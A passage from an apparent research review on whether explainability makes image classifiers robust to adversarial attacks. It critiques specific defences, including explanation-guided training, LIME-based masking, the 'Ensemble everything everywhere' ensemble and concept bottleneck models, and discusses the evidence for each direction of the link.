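More recent methods combine explanations with attacks during training, which makes it harder to see what each contributes. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to keep its answers and its GradCAM maps stable under PGD attacks. They also trained it to match each map to a greyscale copy of the picture, which they used as a rough substitute for marking the important regions.

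They tested the network on eight sets of photographs, using ten rounds of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255). On LabelMe, a set of everyday scenes, it scored 55.66%, while the best of seven other methods scored 7.31%. None of the seven was plain adversarial training, so the comparison exaggerates what the explanations added. Removing one part of the method at a time is more informative. The table gives accuracy under attack on four of the eight sets, two of which come from wildlife cameras:

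| Training | LabelMe | VOC2007 | Camera 46 | Camera 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.24% | 12.96% | 3.61% | 12.13% |
| Guide, without the adversarial part | 11.32% | 17.22% | 4.35% | 26.64% |
| Adversarial part, without the guide | 55.66% | 47.59% | 42.82% | 62.40% |
| Both | 55.66% | 45.18% | 42.40% | 55.27% |

Nearly all the robustness came from the adversarial part. Across the eight sets, adding the guide lowered robust accuracy on five, left it unchanged on one and raised it slightly on two. Matching the guide did not contribute to robustness, but stable explanations may have, because the adversarial part also penalizes changes in the maps.

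The guide sometimes improved the explanations. Chen and colleagues measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the regions its map marked as most important. Confidence fell further with the guide on four of the eight sets, which suggests that those maps were more faithful. On three of those four, robust accuracy was lower with the guide than without it. Better explanations therefore did not reliably come with greater robustness, even within one method.

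In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) used LIME to find spurious features. LIME hides parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. The researchers flagged features that were irrelevant, too sensitive or unstable, then masked them and penalised the network's sensitivity to them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. But the training also included pictures altered by a one-step attack, which could have produced much of this gain, and the reported figures do not separate its effect from that of the LIME-based method.

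At the same budget, the network also scored an average of 84.81% on attacked pictures that already had blur, noise or other damage, well above its score on undamaged ones. Damage should not make pictures easier to classify under attack, so the two tests were probably not comparable, which is a reason for caution. Neither of these 2026 studies used AutoAttack or an attack tailored to its defence.

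### Meaningful attack images from a weak defence

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made clear the need for tailored attacks. Its network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. It reads class scores from several internal layers and combines them by a rule meant to be more robust than a plain average. The defence seemed robust, and attacks on it produced images that looked meaningful to people, as attacks on adversarially trained networks do.

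Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested this defense with attacks adapted to its design and found much lower robustness. The meaningful images had been misleading evidence of robustness, because even when one attack produces a recognisable perturbation, another may still find a fainter one.

This could happen because fine patterns partly cancel out when an attack follows gradients through many noisy copies at several resolutions, so the attack tends to favour broad, visible changes. Randomised smoothing has a similar effect on the gradient but, unlike combining resolutions and layers, it also guarantees some robustness. Although Ganz and colleagues measured robustness separately instead of inferring it from the images, a tailored attack might lower their networks' AutoAttack figures too.

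### Attacking named concepts

Readable gradients are a weak form of explainability. Concept bottleneck models are more explainable because they make each decision in two stages that people can inspect. First, a network estimates a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". A second stage, often linear, then chooses the class using only those concepts, so anyone who knows the concept values can recompute this stage by hand.

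Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied whether the concept layer is itself a point of attack. The model estimated 312 concepts, each between 0 and 1, to tell 15 bird species apart. For a linear second stage with weights w, the smallest change in the concepts that makes class t beat the correct class y has a size of about

$$\frac{\text{gap between the two scores}+\tau}{\|w_t-w_y\|},$$

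where τ is a small constant that ensures a clear win. In the standard model, which was 72.2% accurate, the average was 0.46. An attacker who spread this over all the concepts would change each by less than 0.03. As in the MIT group's example of many weak clues, small changes to many inputs can add up to a wrong answer, and naming the inputs does not prevent it.

Sridhar measured the attack mainly at the concept layer, but a real attacker can change only pixels. How much the pixels must change depends on the first stage, which is still an ordinary, opaque network. The study also didn't test a classifier without a concept layer for comparison, so it shows that concepts don't make a model safe, but not that they make it more vulnerable than usual.

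The proposed defence adds a training term that rewards a larger value of the formula above. According to the abstract, this raises the required change to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but in the detailed results, accuracy at that value is 61.6%. A value over 4,200 also can't be a real distance, because two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 are at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If changing a label really took 4,200, no possible set of concept values could change it, and the model would give every bird the same label.

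The constant τ may be responsible. If training shrinks all the weights and biases of the second stage, the score gap and the denominator shrink together, but τ does not. The formula then gives a larger value even though the decision boundary has not moved, which would be another Goodhart effect.

### Which direction has more support

There is better evidence that robustness makes gradients readable than that readable gradients make a model robust. Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and gradient penalties have all produced readable gradients, sometimes with very small budgets. Noack and colleagues and Ganz and colleagues show that aligning a network's gradients with particular directions can make it more robust. But the directions that worked came from a robust network or pointed towards other classes, and the improvement may not have come from their readability. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's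 defence shows that meaningful attack images can occur without much robustness.

If "explainable" means responding to what people respond to, then explainability implies some robustness by definition. A model that agreed with people on every picture, including slightly altered ones, would have to ignore changes they can't see. Agreement on unaltered pictures is not enough, because ordinary networks can achieve it and still be fooled by such changes. None of these experiments trained a network to match people's judgements of altered pictures.

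A model can be explainable, in the sense that a person can reconstruct its computation, without being robust. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak clues is simple enough to work through by hand, yet easy to fool. The evidence that robustness makes a computation easier to reconstruct is limited, since it comes mainly from Elimadi's circuits in one small language model.
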